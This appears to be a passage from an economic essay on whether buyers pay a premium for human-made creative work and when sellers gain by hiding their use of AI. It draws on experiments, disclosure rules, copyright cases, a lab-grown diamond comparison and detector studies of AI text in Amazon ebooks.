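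Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of this motive so far, and their appeal to generosity had no detectable effect. But the designer was an anonymous participant in an experiment and the price was under a dollar. Murray and Tersigni point to a more favourable case, the artists and journalists who make a living because enough of their audience chooses to pay. These audiences support a person whose name and work they know, often for years, and an experiment with strangers can't reproduce that relationship.

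Moral objections may also grow with knowledge. Scientific American describes experiments in which people rated how acceptable it was to make AI pictures modelled on the work of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla, to earn money or prestige from them, and to call them conventional art. The researchers found that people grew less comfortable as they learned more about how AI art is made, and concluded that moral resistance is learned over time. This suggests that disapproval could spread, although people who disapprove of AI art won't necessarily pay extra for human-made work.

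### Uniqueness, scarcity and status

In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy in base metal. He argued that people prefer the silver one largely because it is costly and so displays wealth. Later researchers have separated the wish to show off from the related wishes to own something unusual and to own something that other people can't have.

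*Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* tested whether people prefer human makers because they want something unusual. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni reasoned that this wish matters most for goods that express who the buyer is. In one study, 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo or having one removed, with the same result whether a person or a robot did the work. On a six-point scale where higher scores meant a stronger preference for the person, the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one.

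Another study ruled out contagion by touch by using printed posters. Participants imagined being doctors and chose between two drawings of a skull, one credited to a human designer and the other to an algorithm. Swapping the credits moved the average preference by about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale when the poster was meant to decorate the office, and by about 1.1 points when it was meant to teach patients anatomy.

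Granulo and colleagues found that the right-hand poster was chosen about equally often for both purposes when a human had designed it, but less often as decoration when an algorithm had. They took this as a sign that people dislike machine work for expressive goods. The experiment can't show that, because everyone chose between one human poster and one algorithmic poster. The same pattern would appear if the left-hand poster looked better on a wall.

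In a study of eyeglasses, participants preferred human-made frames but had no clear preference for human-made lenses. The wish for a unique product explained the difference, while love, quality and importance did not. Christoph Fuchs worked on both this study and research on the handmade effect, which love explained better than uniqueness did. The results may differ because buyers in the handmade research were choosing a gift, while those in the eyeglasses study were choosing something to wear.

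If the premium depends on uniqueness, it may not last. Granulo and colleagues argued that people associate robots with identical copies. An image generator gives a different picture each time, so buyers might come to see AI work as unique too. But Stefano Puntoni, one of the three researchers, says in Brandknew's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* that the wish for uniqueness in expressive goods is unlikely to change with technology, and that the effect might even grow "as machines do more and more things".

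#### Wanting what others can't have

Exclusion can raise a product's value without changing the product. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) found that people would pay more for a good when the experimenters explicitly barred more of the others from getting it. In auctions, randomly excluding some people raised the bids of those who remained and increased expected revenue more than adding bidders did. Imas's April 2026 essay, *What will be scarce?*, reports that willingness to pay roughly doubled. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't show off, and the exclusion was random, so it wasn't a sign of quality.

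Imas connects this to AI through auctions he ran with Graelin Mandel. A human-made print was worth 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, while an AI-generated print was worth 21% more. If each kind sold for $10 as one of many copies, the single copies would sell for $14.40 and $12.10, so scarcity alone would create a 19% premium for the human-made one. Bidders apparently felt that someone could always make more of the AI picture, whatever the seller promised.

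Scarcity gives the clearest reason to expect the premium to grow as AI work becomes more common, but it applies only to some goods. A painting, a signed first edition or a seat at a concert can be scarce, but anyone can stream a song, and one reader buying a paperback doesn't stop another from buying a copy. Scarcity therefore can't explain why people gave lower ratings to short stories that everyone read on a screen for free.

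McGurk and Khachaturov extend the argument to human work in general. They call verified human work a positional good, meaning its value depends partly on other people not having it. They argue that as AI output becomes abundant, work that can be shown to be human becomes scarce by comparison. Checking is costly, which raises the price of verified work, and the high price adds to its status. In the strongest version of this process, called a Veblen effect, a higher price itself attracts more buyers.

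They acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically documented such an effect for human-made goods in markets full of AI work. They treat Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI submissions, as early evidence that a separate market for human art is forming, but not as evidence of a durable price premium. They expect any premium to come mainly from wealthy buyers and to support a limited number of workers. A novelist whose book nobody has verified as human-written would compete with AI books on price.

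#### Whether richer buyers will want more human work

Imas bases a broader prediction on the history of economic growth. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. As food became cheap, people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes account for over three quarters of such shifts between sectors. He argues that if AI makes most goods cheap, people will spend more of their income on things whose value depends on a human provider. He expects this demand to keep growing because it comes from people comparing themselves with others, and having more goods doesn't satisfy it.

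The economist Philip Trammell objects in a comment on the essay. The rich have always spent more than the poor on human-made and human-performed things, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages. Yet human performers account for close to zero percent of total spending. Trammell thinks this is because people kept inventing new things to buy, and he expects AI to speed that up. If so, today's billionaires are a poor guide to what everyone will buy when they are equally rich.

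Imas replies to this argument in the essay. He says craftsmen declined while most households still needed the cheaper shirt or chair, and that spending could return to handmade goods once the cheaper ones cost almost nothing. He also counts teaching, nursing, hospitality and therapy as human goods, and these and similar sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many patients have a human nurse because no machine can yet do the job, so present employment doesn't show how many would pay extra for one. Trammell's historical point is harder to answer, and Imas concedes part of it. He claims only that labour's overall share of income won't fall to zero, not that it will hold up.

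Imas's prediction is about spending on whole kinds of goods. Even if it is right, people could spend far more on live music and private tutors while paying no premium for a human-written thriller.

### Whether attitudes changed between 2023 and 2026

There is little evidence on the trend, because these studies did not repeat one experiment on the same works over the whole period. Raj and colleagues came closest, with experiments that ran from March 2023 to June 2024. Justin Berg, one of the three researchers, calls the penalty "sticky" in Michigan Ross's summary, but his team leaves open whether it will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing spreads. Their texts came from the versions of ChatGPT available then, and the models have improved greatly since.

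Friedrichsen and colleagues found little aversion to AI music in surveys from 2018 and 2021, but then a fall in liking and willingness to pay among pop listeners in 2024. Attitudes may have hardened once people had heard AI songs. The difference could also reflect the change from a survey to an experiment, or from one genre to another.

Opinion about AI in general has clearly worsened. Rogelberg reports a Pew poll from August 2026 in which 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about greater use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in 2022. That question covers much more than art. Still, AI improved quickly over the same years, and if people preferred human work mainly because they doubted AI's quality, opinion would probably have improved too. But buyers may be judging AI by the many poor examples they see, so their view of its quality could lag well behind the best models.

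Two recent tests with real money, Conlon and Schwardmann's on games and Lane and colleagues' on art prints, found no clear premium. Their results can't be compared directly with the 2023 ratings, because people may dislike AI work more and still pay the same for it.

### Lab-grown diamonds

Diamonds show what can happen to a premium for origin when a cheap way to make the same thing arrives. A laboratory can grow a diamond in weeks, either by compressing carbon at high heat or by depositing it from a gas. It is real diamond, as hard and brilliant as a mined one. A jeweller with a magnifying glass can't tell the two apart, so someone who pays more for the mined stone is paying for where it came from.

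Instruments can tell mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones. Most mined diamonds contain nitrogen atoms that have gathered into clusters over a very long time deep in the earth, and growers rarely reproduce this. A screening machine can pass stones with these clusters as mined. The rest, which include nearly all laboratory stones and a small minority of mined ones, go on to further tests. One such test uses strong ultraviolet light, under which the two kinds show different growth patterns.

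Disclosure rules depend on these tests. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, removed the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond, but under its guides sellers should still state clearly that a stone is laboratory-grown. In 2019 it sent eight companies warning letters about their advertising.

Some sellers still passed off laboratory-grown diamonds as natural. In 2012 the International Gemological Institute, which grades stones, reported finding hundreds of them among stones submitted to it as natural. Mixing them in is easiest with the tiny stones that jewellers set by the dozen, because testing one can cost a lot compared with its price. Machines that screen such stones in bulk have since made testing cheaper. In 2021 the Gemological Institute of America warned of a different trick used on larger stones, in which someone engraves a laboratory-grown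 diamond with the report number of a genuine mined one.

The prices of laboratory-grown and mined diamonds have moved far apart. In the mid-2010s a laboratory stone cost perhaps a fifth less than a comparable mined one. Paul Zimnisky, a diamond-industry analyst, estimated that the average retail price of a one-carat laboratory stone fell from $3,410 in January 2020 to $892 in December 2024, while that of a mined one fell from $6,819 in May 2022 to $4,997 by December 2024. De Beers, the mining company, launched a laboratory-grown brand called Lightbox in 2018 at $800 a carat. In May 2025 it announced that it would close the brand, noting that wholesale prices for laboratory-grown jewellery stones had fallen by 90%.

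By the end of 2024 a mined diamond cost about 5.6 times as much as a laboratory-grown one, up from about 1.25 times a decade earlier. Although this premium had grown, mined diamonds sold for over a quarter less than in 2022, and their sellers were losing customers. In surveys by The Knot, a wedding website, the share of engagement rings with a laboratory-grown centre stone rose from 12% in 2019 to 52% in 2024. Laboratory-grown stones explain only part of the fall in mined prices, which also reflected weak demand in China and the end of a pandemic boom.

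The same could happen to illustrators. If AI pictures become nearly free, a human drawing will cost many times as much as an AI one even if its price has halved and most customers have left. A large ratio between the two prices would then not mean that illustrators were doing well.

The comparison with diamonds is limited because the origin of a text is harder to verify. The nitrogen stays in the stone permanently, but a paragraph contains no similar evidence of its origin, and anyone can retype it. Mined diamonds can therefore keep their premium among strangers in a way that unverified novels can't. A book can also be partly AI-written, in any proportion, whereas a stone comes either from a mine or from a laboratory.

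The comparison with diamonds also covers only some of the reasons people prefer human work. Few buyers feel a link to the miner, and a diamond isn't a message from anyone, so its premium rests largely on scarcity, custom and status. A favourite singer's album offers both the link and the message, and may hold its price better. But any number of people can own the album, so it lacks the scarcity that helps a mined stone. Mining companies can also cut supply by closing mines when prices fall, while many people will go on writing novels without pay.

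## What a seller gains by hiding AI use

A jeweller who sells a laboratory-grown diamond as a mined one gains from a cheaper stone and a higher selling price. Only the higher price depends on the lie, since an honest dealer in laboratory-grown stones buys them just as cheaply. AI likewise saves writers and illustrators time whether or not their buyers know about it, so the saved time gives them no reason to hide it. Hiding it gains them only what they would lose by disclosing it.

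In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) present a mathematical model of a platform such as YouTube, where each creator can work without AI, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it. In the model, AI cuts production costs equally whether or not the creator discloses it, so the saving doesn't affect the choice between hiding and disclosing. That choice depends on how much less viewers value work with an AI label, how likely the platform's software is to catch a creator who hides AI use, and what happens to those it catches.

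The saving still matters indirectly, because the chance to hide AI use leads some people to use it who would otherwise have worked by hand. Suppose AI saves a writer $8,000 worth of time on a book, but admitting it would cost her $10,000 in sales. She would write the book herself if she had to admit using AI, but if she can hide it, she uses AI and keeps the $8,000. Some creators in Wu and colleagues' model behave this way, while those whose audiences dislike AI most keep working by hand and those whose audiences hardly mind AI disclose it.

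### What disclosure costs

#### Sales

Most price premiums that researchers have measured with real money are small or undetectable, as with short stories and computer games. A much larger loss appeared on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to unfinished projects. On 29 August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to state on the project page how they had used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended within a year of the change, comparing those with an AI-related keyword in the title or description with all the others. After the rule, the typical AI-related project raised 39.8% less than the comparison predicted and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. These figures imply that the remaining backers also pledged about a fifth less each.

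That 39.8% probably doesn't cleanly measure how much a label reduces what a creative work earns. The keyword search catches gadgets and software that contain AI as well as comics drawn by AI. It also flagged about 15% of all projects, while only 6% of projects after the change carried a disclosure, so most of the projects behind the estimate seem to have disclosed nothing. Either the projects that did disclose lost even more, or something else, such as a growing dislike of AI in general, pulled down the whole group.

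The loss was larger when AI had done most of the work, and smaller when the disclosure was specific and sounded personal. It was also larger when creators were enthusiastic about AI. In Wang and Liang's follow-up experiments, that enthusiasm made people suspect the creator of overselling the technology and then think the creator less competent. A game designer who can say they used AI only to tidy the rulebook has much less to gain from hiding it than one who used it to generate all the artwork.

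#### Access

A seller who discloses AI use can lose income before any buyer sees the work. Fur Affinity, an art site, bans AI-generated pictures, and Cara keeps them out of artists' portfolios. Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital artists, accepts AI work if the seller labels it, but then leaves it out of search results and shop pages, so an honest seller loses nearly every customer who doesn't already have the link. Deezer keeps tracks it tags as fully AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, so they earn fewer royalties. ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for American songwriters, register partly AI-generated songs but not fully AI-generated ones.

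Sellers can face these losses even if buyers don't care who made the work. A musician who wanted a place on a playlist, for example, would still have a reason to hide AI use.

Literary prizes also try to exclude AI work. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their 2026 longlist after investigating whether he had used AI, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). He denies using it. Publishers have also cut ties with accused authors, as Dancey-Downs notes in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*.

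A prize can remove the incentive to hide AI use by accepting AI work. Japan's Hoshi award for short fiction does this, and Yu, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, reports that the organisers counted 491 of its 2,107 latest entries as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, one of them apparently only to name a fictional disease. Few people would disclose such a minor use if they could lose the prize for it.

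#### Copyright

Under American law, a seller who lets AI do the creative work gets no copyright in that work, whether or not she admits using AI, because copyright protects only human authorship. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. This left in place a ruling against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the author of a picture. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the result. People can still protect what they wrote or drew themselves, and their creative selection, arrangement or alteration of AI material.

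The courts have not settled how much human direction is enough for copyright in AI-generated work. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) points to *Allen v. Perlmutter* as the case that may provide guidance. Jason Allen made his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney and edited it in Photoshop. According to FKKS's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the photograph, while the government answers that his prompts only gave ideas to a system that made the expressive choices, and that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had given up his claim to the rest. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

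Hiding AI use can make a work appear to be under copyright when it isn't. Owners of American works must register them before suing a copyist, and applicants are supposed to declare any substantial AI-generated material. An applicant who doesn't declare it may still get a certificate. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information, but most copyists will back down before a case gets that far. Publishers also care about copyright because they pay for exclusive rights, which are worth little if anyone may reprint the text.

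Allen's copyright application shows how hiding AI use can fail. He did not mention AI when he applied in September 2022, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. But the picture had just won a much-publicised prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the officials already knew about it. An obscure picture might well have passed. Success makes exposure more likely, so hiding is safest for people who sell many works that nobody looks at closely.

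### When hiding pays

A short formula combines these losses. Buyers who see a human-made claim can't tell whether it is true, but suppose they know that a share q of such claims are. They will then pay v + qP, where v is what they would pay for the same work as AI work and P is the full human-made premium. A seller who discloses AI use receives v. A seller who hides it receives v + qP, plus A, the value of the access that disclosure would have cost. With probability p someone exposes the hidden use, and the seller then pays a fine F and loses future sales worth R. (In the earlier formula for splitting the gap between labels, p stood for the buyer's belief.) Hiding therefore pays when

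qP + A > p(F + R).

The right-hand side is the expected sanction. The formula leaves out conscience. Many people wouldn't lie for a modest sum even if nobody could catch them, so the formula describes the temptation to lie better than it predicts how many sellers will.

In an invented example, a book earns $20,000 when buyers believe a person wrote it. If disclosing AI use would cut that by 6%, hiding it gains the author $1,200. The 6% matches the fall in ratings that Raj and colleagues measured for AI-credited stories, though revenue could fall by less. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the fine and lost sales must total $60,000, three times the book's earnings, to cancel the gain. If disclosure would cut revenue by 30%, somewhat less than the Kickstarter estimate, the fine and lost sales must total $300,000.

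| Revenue lost by disclosing | Gain from hiding | Sanction needed at a 2% chance of exposure | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1,200 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| 30% | $6,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| 40% | $8,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |

No court is likely to fine the author of one modest book $300,000, so deterrence at a 2% chance of exposure would have to come mostly from R. That works for a novelist with a large and loyal readership, who could lose decades of income. It does little to deter someone who publishes under an invented name, because a name with one book has few future sales to lose and is easy to replace. For such sellers, raising the chance of exposure is more realistic than raising the fine. At a 50% chance, a sanction smaller than the book's revenue is enough in every row.

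Platforms could raise the chance of catching hidden AI use, but they may not want to. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform takes a share of creators' revenue and sets whatever penalty earns it the most. When AI work is poor, the platform punishes hidden use heavily. As AI work improves, the most profitable penalty shrinks, and beyond a certain quality it is zero, because catching a popular creator reduces the value of work that was earning the platform money. At that point, more accurate detection also lowers the platform's profit. The model uses no data from real platforms, which might also worry about their reputation or the law.

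### Dilution of the claim

Hidden AI use also reduces what people who never used AI can earn. The same book is worth $20,000 if buyers are sure that a person wrote it and $14,000 if they know that AI did, so P is $6,000. If buyers learn that only 80% of claims that a book is human-made are true, they will pay $14,000 plus 80% of $6,000, or $18,800. An author who wrote every word herself then loses $1,200 because other sellers lied.

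That $1,200 is also the most she should pay for a certificate, even one that every buyer trusts, because it can do no more than win back the full premium. A certificate would be worth nothing to her if nobody lied, so demand for certificates grows as fraud becomes more common.

Dilution also cuts the liars' gain, from $6,000 to $4,800, which can limit how far false claims spread. Suppose the chance of exposure is 2% and the sanction is $100,000, so the expected sanction is $2,000. If hiding AI use doesn't affect access, a false claim pays as long as the diluted premium, qP, is above $2,000. False claims would then spread until only a third of all claims were true, at which point the honest author would have lost $4,000 of her $6,000 premium. If hiding also wins access worth more than $2,000, the expected sanction no longer limits the spread in this formula, and the premium can fall to zero.

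All of this assumes that buyers know how common false claims are. Many probably underestimate it. In Deezer's survey, most users thought the service had never recommended them a fully AI-generated song. While buyers are too trusting, honest authors lose little and each false claim earns close to the full premium. Honest authors' losses might then come suddenly, after a scandal.

### Why silence does not give sellers away

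In theory, honest sellers can solve the problem without any law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free, buyers will assume the worst of any who stay silent. Suppose five books are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% human-written, and buyers pay a premium in proportion, up to $6,000. If every author stays silent, buyers assume the average and add $3,000 to the price of each book. The first author can prove that her book deserves $6,000, so she does. The other four books average 37.5%, and buyers now add only $2,250 to each, so the second author proves that his deserves $4,500. The next two authors follow for the same reason. Only the last author stays silent, so buyers conclude that AI wrote the whole book and pay no premium. Economists call this process unravelling.

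Unravelling needs proof, and human authors have no easy way to prove that they wrote something themselves, because a liar can make the same claim. Authors can easily establish only that they did use AI, since nobody doubts that admission, but making it costs them money.

Proving that a person wrote something can take a lot of work, as a literary dispute in 2026 showed. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story. Days later *The Atlantic* reported that an AI detector had flagged almost all of it as machine-written. According to NPR, the prize's organizers brought in experts, who spent a month interviewing the people involved and examining his drafts and file timestamps. They concluded that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and he kept the award and its $13,000. Some people still believe the detector, and an ordinary paperback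 would not get such a thorough investigation.

If proof costs $1,500 in the example above and 80% of claims are true, the honest author would win back only $1,200 by proving that she wrote her book, so she doesn't bother. Buyers then can't tell her from a liar, who also offers no proof. Proof is worth buying only when more than a quarter of claims are false.

In an appendix to their paper, McGurk and Khachaturov state the general condition that a human-made label informs buyers only if faking it costs more than the premium and proving it costs less. With an expected sanction of $2,000 and a premium of $6,000, faking costs too little, however cheap proof becomes. A larger premium doesn't help, because it makes proof more worthwhile but also makes lying more profitable. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the premium to rise as AI work spreads and the cost of faking to fall as imitation improves,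 unless verification keeps pace. They also see a built-in protection, since putting a human-made label on AI work defeats the claim, but a buyer who can't tell that the label is false will still pay for it.

Unravelling also requires buyers to treat silence as suspicious, and in some trades they don't. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 freelancers (39%) said they reveal AI use only if the client asks, and three said they would not reveal it at all. Many thought AI was so common that raising the subject unprompted felt unnecessary or awkward. Clients who brought it up before hiring usually gave only a general impression of whether they approved. Some of these freelancers may be deceiving clients who assume they work unaided, while others have clients who already assume they use AI.

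When proving that a work is human-made is too expensive, the market can fail in the way the economist George Akerlof described for used cars in 1970. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, the average gets worse, and the price falls again. In the example, a novelist who needs $17,000 to make writing a book without AI worthwhile stops once fewer than half of the claims of human authorship are true. Her leaving lowers the share of true claims further, which drives out authors who would have accepted a little less.

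The book market is less fragile than Akerlof's used-car market for two reasons. Many people write for little or no money and won't leave when the price drops. The AI books that replace human-written ones may also be good, so readers could still have plenty to enjoy. But they could no longer knowingly choose a human author unless they already knew and trusted the writer.

### What silence earns

A seller can collect part of the premium without making a false claim, because buyers often assume that a work is human-made. The best evidence comes from the AI Art Turing Test, the online picture test that *Beauty Is Human* reanalysed. The blog Astral Codex Ten ran it in 2024 with 11,123 participants. They were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human the picture looked to participants overall and how often each person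 answered "human".

People thought a human had made their AI-made favourite 68% of the time, while others who judged the same pictures thought so 46% of the time. If buyers were fooled at these rates and paid a $6,000 premium whenever they believed a work was human-made, an unlabelled AI work would earn an average premium of about $4,100 from people who loved it and about $2,800 from others. Most buyers like the pictures they buy. The test-takers had also been told that about half of the pictures were AI-made, a warning that buyers usually do not get.

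Even among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% chose an AI-made work as their favourite, believing that a person had made it. These buyers would presumably pay the largest premium for human-made work, and a seller who doesn't disclose AI use can collect it from them.

The poetry experiment in the same paper suggests that a buyer's own guess about authorship is associated with about as large a difference in ratings as a label produces. Telling readers that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised their ratings by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. Readers who were told nothing rated the poems they took to be human 0.89 points higher than those they took to be AI-written.

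This doesn't prove that sellers earn the premium by staying silent, because people may have liked a work before they came to believe a human made it. Neither dataset includes a purchase, and the art test drew its participants from the readers of a single blog. But if the belief does add value, a seller who stays silent gets most of the benefit with less risk than one who lies. A seller who makes no false statement may not face a fine, unless a law or a platform's rules require disclosure, and one who gets caught can say that nobody asked.

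### The cost of being found out

Exposure would deter sellers from hiding AI use if it hurt them much more than disclosing it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, summarised in Ober (2025), *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only done the proofreading or that a person had checked the result. Wang and Liang found that a specific statement reduces the loss, which fits these results if some loss remains.

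The abstract of Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* reports that people who admit to using AI lose less trust than people exposed by a third party. It attributes the loss to a feeling that using AI isn't a legitimate way to do the work. The penalty was smaller among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, but it did not disappear. It also remained when disclosure was compulsory, so a seller can't avoid it by saying the rules required the label.

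Despite that result, a seller is often better off hiding AI use. A designer who discloses it is certain to lose 20% of her clients' trust. Suppose that exposure would destroy all of their trust and that her income is proportional to it. Hiding then loses her more income on average than disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. At a 2% chance, exposure would have to be more than 50 times as damaging as disclosure, but losing all of their trust is only five times as damaging as losing 20% of it.

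Exposure can do that much damage only if it also harms work that had nothing to do with AI. A designer who hides having used AI for one client in ten risks all ten relationships to protect a fifth of the value of one, so she does better to admit it once the chance of exposure is above 2%. A designer who uses AI for every client has no AI-free work to protect, so her threshold stays at 20%. Fear of exposure therefore deters concealment most among occasional users and least among those who generate everything.

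Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the trust penalty for disclosing AI use will last. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, they write that disclosure may come to seem less suspect as AI becomes more common and reliable. If it does, sellers' main reason to hide AI use will weaken, although bans and prize rules could still give them some reason to hide it.

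False accusations also weaken deterrence, because the threat of exposure discourages hiding only if honest writers are much less likely to be accused. Suppose a secret AI user has a 2% chance of exposure, a writer who works by hand has a 1% chance of being falsely accused, and either would lose $100,000. The secret user's expected loss is $2,000 and the honest writer's is $1,000. Working by hand therefore saves only $1,000, half of what it would save if there were no false accusations. The risk may also fall unevenly, and writers who expect suspicion whatever they do get less protection from working honestly. All the writers in the prize disputes that NPR describes were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism.

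## How much AI work is sold without saying so

Nobody knows how many sellers hide their use of AI, because those who succeed leave no record of it. But researchers can run thousands of works through an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI produced a work, and check how often sellers of the flagged works disclose the use of AI. They have done this most thoroughly for self-published novels on Amazon.

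### Self-published novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined 14,419 novels published as ebooks between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. The researchers ran each book's full text through a detector called Pangram and scored the book by the share of its passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. They took sales figures from a large publisher's database that covers about 95% of daily ebook sales on Amazon.

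The table gives the results for pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale.

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% of the book | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

One novel in five was AI-heavy, meaning that Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its text as AI-generated. On average, an AI-heavy novel sold about half as many copies and earned about half as much as one with no detected AI text. Novels with more than 50% AI text also earned less than their share, making up 15.0% of the sample but 7.1% of the revenue.

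The 12.1% share of sales is an average over more than three years, and the current share is higher. AI-heavy novels accounted for almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, when novels with less AI text accounted for another 19%. The sample leaves out everything from before 2023 and almost everything from traditional publishers, so the AI-heavy share of all the fiction Amazon sells is almost certainly smaller.

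A few AI-heavy novels sold very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and each of the top fifteen brought in at least $220,000 before Amazon's commission. Eight titles under one author name together brought in $1.7 million.

Other sellers rely on volume. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on Amazon and tries to add ten a week. Some have never sold a copy. Coral Hart published 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 per title. A seller with 21 names can lose one to a scandal and keep selling under the other 20. Johns described his methods to *The New York Times*, but Amazon's customers don't necessarily read it. One reviewer of a book under his name complained that Amazon sells such work "without at least informing its customers".

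### New ebooks of all kinds

The AI share is much higher among new ebooks in general. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, sampled all thirty of Amazon's ebook categories, including nonfiction. They ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books and counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human. The AI share was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

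Reimers and Waldfogel also checked this result without a detector. New ebook releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all of the growth, about 200,000 of the 300,000 are AI books, or 67%, close to what Pangram found. The check depends on release counts they took from Amazon's search results. Amazon says its internal figures don't show that much growth, but it would not share them, according to FlowingData.

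The two studies' figures differ so much partly because the studies counted different books. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out novels that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million sellers, and many AI books sell almost nothing. They also studied only fiction, whereas releases grew fastest in nonfiction, with travel books up about ninefold. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports that Originality.AI, which sells an AI detector, flagged 63% of more than 2,000 recent religious books on Amazon.

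AI books in the broader sample also reached fewer readers. Reimers and Waldfogel expect them to collect 61% fewer customer ratings over six years than human-written books of the same category and month. Most of that gap arises because less experienced and less popular authors are more likely to use AI. A little over a third of it remains in comparisons of books the same author published with and without AI.

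Both studies will have missed some AI text. Dibia points out that detectors do far worse on prose from models further trained on a particular author's books. Professional sellers are probably the most likely to use such models.

### What non-disclosure means on Amazon

Amazon's rules let authors sell books containing AI-generated material without telling readers. Its *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations, but they don't mention telling readers. Text that an AI tool created counts as AI-generated even after heavy editing. If the author wrote the text and used AI only to edit it or to come up with ideas, the book counts as AI-assisted, and she doesn't have to declare it. When the rule began in 2023, Amazon did not intend to identify AI books publicly, according to Publishers Weekly. Reimers and Waldfogel note that it still doesn't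 pass authors' disclosures on to customers.

A novel with undisclosed AI text could therefore have gone on sale in several ways. The author may have told Amazon about the AI text, and Amazon didn't tell readers. She may have lied to Amazon. Or she may have written the book herself and had a model polish it, which she did not need to declare. Pangram may still have counted the polished passages, because its score includes every passage it doesn't label as human-written. Only the author who lied broke the disclosure rule, but readers aren't told about the AI use in any of these cases.

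Amazon could estimate how many authors lied about using AI by comparing their answers with detector results. Outsiders don't have the answers, so they can't tell an author who lied to Amazon from one who thought that telling Amazon was enough. Falsely advertising a book as written without AI would break a different rule in Amazon's guidelines, which forbids descriptions meant to mislead customers.

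### How far sales depend on silence

Some people who buy AI-heavy novels would still buy them if a label mentioned AI, but it is unclear from sales figures how many. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that non-disclosure may give AI books an advantage, but they have no data to test this. As another explanation, they propose that some pen names may build a following by releasing titles faster than a human author could. To test the effect of labelling directly, a shop would need to label some AI novels at random and leave others unlabelled.

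Earlier studies allow a rough estimate of how much revenue a label would remove. Abel and Johnson's data on short stories were compatible with readers paying up to about 14% less for AI work, and AI-related projects on Kickstarter raised about 40% less after its disclosure rule. AI-heavy novels now earn 11.3% of the sample's revenue, so the sample's total revenue would fall by 1.6% if a label cut their revenue by 14%, and by 4.5% if it cut their revenue by 40%. The loss could be larger if Amazon also stopped recommending labelled books.

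Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the benefit readers got from new ebooks by about 7% in 2025. They infer this benefit from how much people used the books, so if some readers would have avoided a book had they known AI wrote it, part of the estimated gain depends on their not knowing. A later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest.

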